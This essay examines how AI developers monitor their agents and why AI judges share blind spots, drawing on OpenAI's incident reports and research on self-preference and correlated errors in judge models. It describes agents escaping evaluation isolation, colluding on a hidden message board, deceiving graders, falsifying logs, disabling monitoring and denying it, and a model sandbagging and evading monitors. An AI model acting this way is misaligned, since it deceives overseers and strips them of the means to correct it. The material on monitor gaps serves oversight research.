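If two watchers each miss 10% of bad sessions and their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of bad sessions. With a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1, the second watcher adds nothing. Models from one company share much of their training data and methods, so their misses probably overlap, and a model may be less likely to flag work that resembles its own. The misses of a watcher from another company would probably overlap less, but OpenAI would have to show a competitor its internal code.

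*Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a comparison in the Spanish-language technology publication Diario TI, reports that Anthropic, by contrast, uses monitors that are weaker than the models they check. A weaker model is less likely to share a new model's aims but more likely to misunderstand what it did. When an evaluator from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried out part of Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks, very basic attempts at manipulation fooled the monitors.

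OpenAI chooses and configures whichever model does the judging. Its Safety Advisory Group, which assesses whether safeguards are adequate, consists of the company's own safety leaders. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Some of the people with authority over safeguards therefore rank above the managers who want a model finished, but all of them are within OpenAI.

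Agents can sometimes change the systems that monitor them. The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times story, describes two cases from October. One agent turned off automatic notices to an OpenAI team. Days later, another removed a monitoring system during a different task and told staff it had not. OpenAI said that both agents had considered whether to keep the controls, but had read its standard coding instructions as permission to weaken them. Even without scheming, a coding agent with access to the monitoring code can damage it during ordinary work, so someone other than the agent and its user has to approve changes to that code.

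### What OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face breach

The July incident began in ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards in its public products, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions, mostly to look for ways to cheat on the test.

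OpenAI later conceded that its behavioural monitor was not running on these evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's August incident report explains that the company had concentrated this kind of monitoring on internal coding rather than on research. The 99.9% figure was a share of coding traffic, so it could be accurate even though the monitor covered none of the agents that caused the breach.

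OpenAI did have conventional security tools in the research environment, and people noticed several signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the board in June |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
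| 5 July | After a shared service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter limits and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had breached its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer asking about its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | Responders began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |
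| 20 July | OpenAI matched stolen credentials with Hugging Face's findings | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

The agents breached Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI learned of its part in the attack a week after it ended, by which time Hugging Face had already announced the breach. Agents had been back on the internet since 8 July, more than eleven days before the alert of 19 July.

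Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The failure to act seems to me to involve more than gaps in monitoring coverage, because responders had correctly traced the June alert to its source.

They judged it to be a problem with a test run, and the leaders of incident response did not learn how much the agents were communicating. A better monitor would not have helped if the person who received its alert had made the same judgement.

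A risk score could have pointed reviewers to the runs most likely to reveal the message board. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Reading a few dozen sessions on unsolved tasks would have taken little effort and had a good chance of finding the board.

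### What the written reasoning revealed afterwards

OpenAI's logs contained plenty of evidence of misbehavior, but OpenAI did not search them for it in time. It later used models to review the reasoning from millions of past training and evaluation runs. In runs that had helped produce the main model behind the attack, cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased as training went on. The agents had often reasoned explicitly about trying to deceive the automated graders.

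OpenAI then replayed the recorded incident with its newer monitoring on. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this result. The replay also tested the system on an incident its designers had just studied, and it can't show whether the person on call would have stopped the run.

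OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days of work at its offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the three were free to say whether it had removed anything important, and they reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

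They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had started out wanting only to pass a test, but some knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This weakens Williams's case for strong watchers, because it shows that agents obsessed with their task can still collude.

The investigation's agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned repairs would be enough. Wijk and colleagues therefore offer strong evidence about what the agents did but almost none about why oversight missed it. OpenAI's report is the main source on that question.

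The roughly 1,300 transcripts were also too long for the investigators to read in full, often running to millions of tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to find patterns and select passages. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that took the investigators some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case in which it lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed one. OpenAI neither employed nor paid the investigators, but the model they relied on might have shared the faults of the agents it examined.

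In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also made the log show a different action from the one they took. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reports that the manipulation attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may concern different logs, but an auditor should be able to tell which log is accurate.

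The agents discussed falsifying their actions but showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning. In this incident, their chain of thought was often better evidence than the record of their actions, because they wrote down their plans and did not try to hide them.

### Wider coverage and its gaps

In August OpenAI extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for its results) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds an estimated 20% to the monitored models' use of computing power. That is several times Apollo's estimate of the extra cost of Watcher Live.

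It also changed what happens after an alert. In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concern. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to Diario TI, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened the barriers. One success isn't enough to establish a detection rate, but unlike in the replay, nobody chose this event in advance.

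By late October, OpenAI was monitoring all models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, in every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

Such coverage figures need checking too. A researcher from METR and another from Redwood examined the monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring might have gone unreviewed between May and July, a hundred times the gap OpenAI had reported in March. The figures cover different months, so the March figure may have been right when OpenAI published it, but coverage can evidently shrink without the company noticing.

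The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the evaluators also found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. A monitoring gap that an agent can cause is worse than its average size suggests. If 10% of sessions escape review by accident, a misbehaving agent still has a 90% chance of being checked, but an agent that can arrange to be in that 10% has no chance of being checked.

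A model may also review a session without any person being told. According to Diario TI, outside frontier training OpenAI's alerts reach human responders only during working hours, and they are switched off for internal Codex traffic. A 40-hour week leaves 76% of the week uncovered, and the breach of Hugging Face began on a Saturday. OpenAI's August plan included round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts, so the October limits may apply to less severe ones.

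Anthropic has a similar weakness. It checks only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic, and the unauthorised actions in its own cyber evaluations took place in that traffic. Even an incident spread over 100 sessions would have only about an 18% chance of appearing in such a sample.

### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to read

This monitoring depends on what OpenAI calls monitorability, or how reliably a watcher can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it reported that monitorability had declined. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the internal watchers while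 carrying out sabotage.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. These tests measure what Astra can do when instructed and don't show how it behaves in ordinary work. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in innocent-looking reasoning, and inferred that it can probably evade the monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning. A model that has to write down a long calculation can't easily leave out the part that matters.

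OpenAI presents Astra as better behaved than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misconduct as Sol. But flags depend on detection as well as behaviour:

$$\frac{\text{Astra's flags}}{\text{Sol's flags}} = \frac{\text{Astra's misconduct rate}}{\text{Sol's misconduct rate}} \times \frac{\text{share caught for Astra}}{\text{share caught for Sol}}$$

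The left side is about 0.5, so Astra may misbehave half as often, or it may misbehave just as often while the watcher catches half as much of it. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, and it would be surprising if detection had halved in ordinary coding. Still, a flag count is weak evidence of improvement when the model is harder to monitor. Human reviewers could test which explanation is right by auditing the actions in a random sample of both models' sessions, without relying on the models' reasoning.

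According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but warned that it was "fragile". Astra's system card, quoted by The Stack, reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

Part of the concern is about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about competitors taking the technique further, until no one could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

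Training can also make reasoning less reliable as evidence. If developers penalise a model whenever a watcher finds a bad intention in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing the intention down while still acting on it. Anthropic says it does not train its models against the watcher that looks for cheating in training. OpenAI's plans after the July incident include more reward models that discourage misconduct during training. These could make the reasoning less reliable as evidence if they score the reasoning itself and not only the actions.

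OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. Its activation probes are one candidate, since they don't depend on what a model writes. But OpenAI is still evaluating whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, so it sends on the random 5%.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that AI developers can't yet make them as rigorous as those used in aviation and nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour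 nobody predicted.

A safety case would make the missing figures harder to overlook. If the case for a training run's safety rests on a monitor catching misconduct, it needs an estimate of how much the monitor misses for that model and that kind of work. It also needs evidence that the monitor covers the run and that someone will respond to alerts at night. The March disclosure could not have supported such a case for ExploitGym, regardless of the alert counts it reported.

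By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. It had also paused internal training and held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and the board's committee oversees them. OpenAI thus accepts delays based on its own reviews, but outsiders have little way to tell whether a particular review was sound.

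In December the company proposed that AI developers adopt shared safety checks, starting with a check of how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the proposal does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass. If each developer tests its own models with its own watcher, a model could pass because the watcher and the test miss the same problems.

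## Experiments on AI models that judge other AI models

Two watchers that each miss 10% of failures will, as calculated for OpenAI's monitors, both miss 1% if their misses are independent and 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. In practice, two watchers seldom have the same miss rate. With rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

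Shared errors also matter when an agent has only one watcher, so OpenAI and other companies that use their own models as watchers need to know how much the errors of related models overlap.

In most experiments on this question, a language model acts as a judge by scoring a piece of work or picking the better of two. Researchers have repeatedly found that judges give high scores to work from their own model. The cause could be a bias towards familiar style, a gap in knowledge that the judge shares with the author, or simply that the work is better. Rewording the text before the judge reads it might reduce the bias towards familiar style, but it can't supply knowledge that the judge lacks.

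### A bias towards familiar text

The best-known early experiment is in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model from Meta summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by human writers, without being told who wrote which. In a second version, each model rated one summary at a time from 1 to 5.

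For each pair of models, the researchers added the average probabilities with which each model chose its own summary. If both models had judged only quality and agreed about it, the sum would have been 1, for example 0.7 for the better writer and 0.3 for the other. Every sum was above 1, so at least one model in each pair overrated its own summaries.

The models could also recognise their own writing to some extent. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. After extra training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified theirs more than 90% of the time, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Panickssery and colleagues took this as evidence that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that the correlation doesn't prove it.

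A judge model may favor its own writing without recognizing it as its own. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes judges as treating probable text as good text. Because a model uses these probabilities to write, it assigns high probability to its own writing, and also to much of what closely related models write.

These experiments differ greatly from a watcher's work. A watcher usually judges one action by its consequences, and style matters less for a database command than for a news summary. When the models rated one summary at a time, as a watcher would, Llama 2 gave all sources similar scores. Llama 2 was also a poor judge. Swapping the order of two summaries changed its choice 89% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 and 25% for GPT-4.

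### When the preferred work is better

A model that is better at mathematics than its rivals should prefer its own solutions. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks with answers a computer can check, to separate deserved preference from bias. Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers to mathematics, general knowledge and programming tasks with those of seven other models.

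The strongest models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified. When only one of two mathematics answers was right and the largest Qwen model preferred its own, its own was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Weaker models generally did this less often.

A strong model used as both agent and watcher could therefore leave fewer undetected errors than a weak one, even if it approves a larger share of its own errors. Suppose that a strong model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and approves 86% of those wrong answers, while a weak one gets 40 wrong and approves half. The strong model leaves 8.6 undetected errors and the weak one leaves 20. Someone who compared only the approval rates would choose the weak model, and someone who relied on the strong model's high accuracy might overestimate how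 much its review of its own work helps.

The 86% looks like vanity, but Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a duller explanation. Models tend to judge badly on questions that they can't answer themselves. If so, a judge might choose another model's wrong answer just as readily as its own. The researchers tested this by swapping the judge's wrong answer for a wrong answer from a different model and measuring the difference:

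$$\Delta s = P(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's wrong answer})$$

The competing answer was the same in both comparisons. Rerunning four earlier studies this way, including those by Panickssery and by Chen, removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In a reading test, for example, a small Llama 3.1 model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% and gave other models' wrong answers a higher one.

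Some self-preference remained after the correction, and it may grow with capability. On a set of open-ended requests, the three smallest Qwen models showed none, while the next three sizes favoured their own inferior answers by about 5, 9 and 12 percentage points. This result comes from only one family of older models on one test. Other AI models decided which answers were inferior, so those verdicts may have been biased too.

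*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges and found no significant self-preference after accounting for quality. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, had the largest gap between the scores it gave itself and those it gave others, but nearly every other judge also ranked its work among the best. Much of the remaining gap came from two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. But the judges differed considerably from one another, so an average near zero could hide a few that favour themselves.

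Roytburg's correction matters less to an auditor than to someone studying bias. If a judge approves its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, the error still gets through, and hiding which model wrote the answer would not prevent that.

### Sharing the same gaps

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the paper counted how often their answers matched on questions both got wrong. On the leaderboard with 349 models, the answers matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the one with 71 models, they matched 60% of the time, compared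 with 33% at random.

Matching wrong answers are dangerous when a judge has no answer key and relies on its own answer. Suppose that a judge is itself wrong on half of the questions that an agent gets wrong. It approves the agent's error only if both gave the same wrong answer, so it misses:

- 17% of the agent's errors if their wrong answers match a third of the time, as chance would have it;
- 30% if they match 60% of the time, the average on the smaller leaderboard;
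- 49% if they match 97% of the time, as they did for two closely related Llama models.

Kim and colleagues simulated judges of this kind. As expected, the judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks a correct answer as an error.

Shared training may not explain all of the agreement. Some wrong answers tempt people too, and mistakes in the answer key would make good models appear to err together. The comparison with random guessing therefore probably overstates how much of the agreement comes from the models' similarity.

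Goel, Strüber and colleagues developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree on most questions just because both are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor guide to whether they fail together. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on an older measure:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

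Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Two watchers that each miss 10% of failures would agree on 82% of them if they were independent (81% that both catch and 1% that both miss). If they both miss 5.5%, they agree on 91%, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.91-0.82}{1-0.82} = 0.5$$

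which in this case equals the correlation. Raw agreement has risen only from 82% to 91%, while the share of failures that get past both has risen more than fivefold.

The researchers' own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, keeps this formula but changes its two ingredients. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice:

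$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{questions}}\ \sum_{\text{options}} p_1\,p_2$$

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\times \text{average of } \frac{1}{k-1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to an option, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are their average probabilities for the correct option, and $k$ is the number of options in a question. The result lies between −1 and 1. Zero means the two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would.

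Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges favor models similar to themselves, using 8,707 hard exam questions. First, 39 models answered the questions as multiple choice, and the researchers used those answers to measure how similar the models were. The models then answered the same questions in free form, and nine judges marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers accounted for each model's true accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen 2.5 judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

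This setting is closer to a watcher's job because the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on one piece of work. But it is still an exam, whereas a watcher over a software agent can often look at a file or a test result and so depends less on what it already knows. The study also can't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities.

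Kim and colleagues also tested a task that organisations actually give to AI systems. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairings by hand. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from the human ratings was about 0.65. Part of this high correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because if the human rater was too harsh on a résumé, every model would appear too generous.

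### A watcher that reviews its own action

Coding agents sometimes review their own changes before submitting them. The cheapest way to get this review is to ask the agent a follow-up question in the same conversation, because the material doesn't have to be loaded again. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the agent's verdict. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

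The researchers compared three arrangements on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A model rated its own action in the same reply that produced it, in the next turn when asked, or in a new conversation where a user presented the action for review. The tasks included fixing real software bugs, where the researchers could run tests to check the fixes, and handling emails with confidential attachments.

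In the bug-fixing task, the model had an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated fixes in a new conversation, meaning it had a 99% chance of rating a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen failing one. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its own fix in the next turn and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. It therefore misordered about 11 pairs in 100 in the same reply, compared with 1 in 100 in a new conversation. The scores rose mainly for failing fixes, which are the ones a review has to catch.

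The effect was larger in some security tests. The researchers planted code comments containing instructions to write something unsafe, and kept only the cases in which the agent obeyed. In one version, a model was five times as likely to approve the unsafe change when it judged its own work in the conversation that produced it. In the email tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation and 0 in the original one. Swings in the opposite direction were one-fifth to one-tenth as common.

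Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code usually changed its ratings by less than half a point out of 10. The bias came from where the work appeared in the conversation and was strongest when the model had actually produced it. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of that benefit after applying their correction.

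A company can largely avoid this problem by copying the action into a new conversation before asking the model to judge it. But the company may not notice the problem if it tests the monitor on a fixed set of examples. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated code that another model had written, its AUROC was 0.99 in every arrangement. A company that relied on that test would expect 0.99 but could get 0.89 when the model reviews its own code.

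This experiment most closely resembles deployment of those described here, because it used the kinds of coding and office tasks that companies give to agents. But the exchanges were short, and the researchers had few cases of a model doing something seriously harmful without prompting. They say it is unclear how large the effect would be over a long session.

### Judges who know what a low score would do

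A watcher might also go easy on an agent to protect it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that AI models can cooperate against their operators' wishes, and a watcher that cooperated with the agent it was checking would be worse than one with gaps in its knowledge. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested for leniency by telling AI judges what would happen to the model they were judging.

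Three judges, one from Qwen and two from DeepSeek, marked the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. One set mentioned no consequences. Each of the other three added a sentence stating that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users.

The clearest changes came on borderline answers, such as an accurate account of dangerous chemical reactions that left out the safety warnings. Here are the results for 150 such answers from one of the tests:

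| Judge | Marked unsafe, no consequences mentioned | Change: retraining | Change: shutdown | Change: wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | −6.0 points | −5.3 points | −4.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version | 33.1% | −7.1 points | −2.3 points | −9.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | −6.0 points | −5.3 points | −7.3 points |

All the changes are towards leniency, but they don't fit well with the idea that the judges were shielding other models. A judge shielding another model should be most lenient when a low score means permanent shutdown, yet all three were more lenient when a low score meant retraining. Two were most lenient when a high score would mean wide release, which doesn't threaten the model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has given the judges a general tendency to avoid conflict.

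The experiment also didn't test the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence, so any extra sentence might have had some effect. The largest change, 9.8 points, is about 15 answers. Most of the answers came from models other than the judges, so the results can't show whether a judge is more protective of models related to it.

The most useful finding for auditors is that the smaller DeepSeek judge's written reasoning gave no hint that the extra sentence mattered. The judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, and a keyword search of 4,560 of these texts found no mention of the consequences. The simplest precaution is to leave the consequences out of a judge's instructions.

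### A stronger watcher or a more different one

If related models share faults, an organisation might choose a weaker watcher from an unrelated family. Whether that is wise depends on whether the weaker watcher works alone or alongside another. The table applies the formula at the start of this section to a watcher that misses 10% of failures, paired with each of several possible partners. The correlations are invented for illustration.

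| Second watcher | Failures it misses alone | Correlation with the first | Failures that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, related | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Stronger, related | 5% | 0.5 | 3.8% |
| Weaker, unrelated | 30% | 0 | 3.0% |
| Weaker, slightly related | 30% | 0.2 | 5.7% |
| Stronger, slightly related | 5% | 0.2 | 1.8% |

A monitor that misses 30% of failures would be a poor choice to work alone, unless a stronger monitor misses even more of this agent's errors. As a partner, it does slightly better than the stronger, related model, but only if its errors are uncorrelated with its partner's. With a correlation of just 0.2, the stronger model is the better partner.

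The experiments give several reasons to prefer a strong judge. In Chen's tests, how well a model did a task correlated at 0.71 to 0.90 with how well it judged others' work on that task. Similarity to the model being judged also influenced strong judges less. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the correlation between similarity and marks, after allowing for accuracy, was 0.60 to 0.65 for the five smaller judges and 0.35 to 0.45 for the four larger ones. A weak watcher also raises more false alarms about a strong agent, because it marks correct work as wrong when it can't follow the reasoning. Since most flags are false even with a good watcher, the added false alarms could take more of the reviewers' time than the extra detections justify.

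There is also evidence that a weak model can have information that a stronger one lacks. Goel and colleagues had small models label training data for larger ones, in 12 pairings on 15 language tasks. The larger models improved more when their errors differed more from those of the small model. Part of the reason was that the larger models sometimes performed worse than the small one, so on some questions they learned from its labels what training on the true answers had not taught them. This result concerns training and may not carry over fully to checking, but it suggests that a weaker model's verdicts can contain new information.

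Ideally, then, the second watcher would be strong and different. The obvious choice is to buy one from another company, which removes some bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that controlled for quality and still found that judges favour models from their own family. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends using one family of models only for judging, but warns that some bias may persist because different companies train on much of the same text.

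Using a watcher from a different company seems to bring only a modest gain. In Kim's analysis, with other factors held equal, two models from the same company gave matching wrong answers 7 percentage points more often on one leaderboard and 2 points more often on the other. Accuracy had a comparable or larger effect. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 5 points more often on the first leaderboard and 13 on the second. Goel and colleagues also found, among 130 models, that better models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. The strongest watchers on the market may therefore make the most similar mistakes.

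Models from different companies aren't necessarily different. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

A hiring simulation illustrates how little a large panel can add. Each of 20 firms picked one of the language models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' choices had been independent, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. In the simulation, about 20% received none. Part of this gap arose because some firms happened to pick the same model, and because models that judge well should agree that some applicants are unsuitable. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected still had far fewer second chances than 20 independent firms would have offered.

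Checks that don't use a language model may be less likely than an AI judge to make the same errors as the model being checked. A rule that blocks bulk deletions, a test that runs the code, or a count of the records that changed can also fail, but probably for reasons other than a misread document. These checks cover only the failures that someone thought to test for.

An organisation can measure how much two watchers' misses overlap by giving both the same 200 known failures. If each watcher misses 10% of them, about 2 failures should get past both if their misses are independent, and about 11 if the correlation is 0.5. Most tests of this size would detect that difference. The failures should come from the organisation's own agents, since a watcher that does well on another model's mistakes may still miss the mistakes these agents make.

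## Pollution auditors and inspectors in Gujarat

A checker that shares no faults with the party it checks can still file a false report if telling the truth would lose it a customer. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured this problem in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB), which regulates about 20,000 plants, let them change the rules for a random half of the plants they studied. In one experiment, they changed who chose and paid the plants' auditors. In the other, they paid for extra government inspections and chose at random where the inspectors went.

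### Auditors whom the plants hired

The Gujarat High Court set up the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Every year, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB).

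The system had some safeguards against conflicts of interest. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and GPCB could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant still chose and paid its auditor. GPCB considered the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that GPCB never followed up on them.

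Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit. A full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost an auditor about 40,000 rupees. An auditor who did all the work at the average price would have lost money, so many were probably skipping measurements.

### The new terms

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report on a trial with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, 233 of the plants had to accept new terms, and the other 240 kept the old system. The new terms had four parts:

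- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without notice, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'.

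The colleges were certified for a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors for these clients. Each auditor made many visits. At a 20% re-check rate, an auditor who invented the readings on ten visits would have had only an 11% chance ($0.8^{10}$) of avoiding every re-check.

To set the fees, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{auditor's reading} - \text{engineers' reading}}{\text{standard deviation of the engineers' readings}}$$

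They averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The score keeps its plus or minus sign, so honest differences tend to cancel out. Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor's reading will sometimes be higher than the engineers' and sometimes lower. An auditor who always reports low readings gets a negative average. An auditor could offset a reading that is too low with one that is too high, but a plant that wants a clean report is unlikely to want the high reading.

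### How the reports changed

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at some plants that were still under the old system. The auditors there did not know this might happen, and the results affected neither their pay nor GPCB's decisions. The researchers could therefore compare reported pollution with measured pollution in both groups.

| Comparison of audits with the engineers' readings | Old system | New terms |
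|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in the audits, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| The same excess, water pollutants | 27 points | 11 points |
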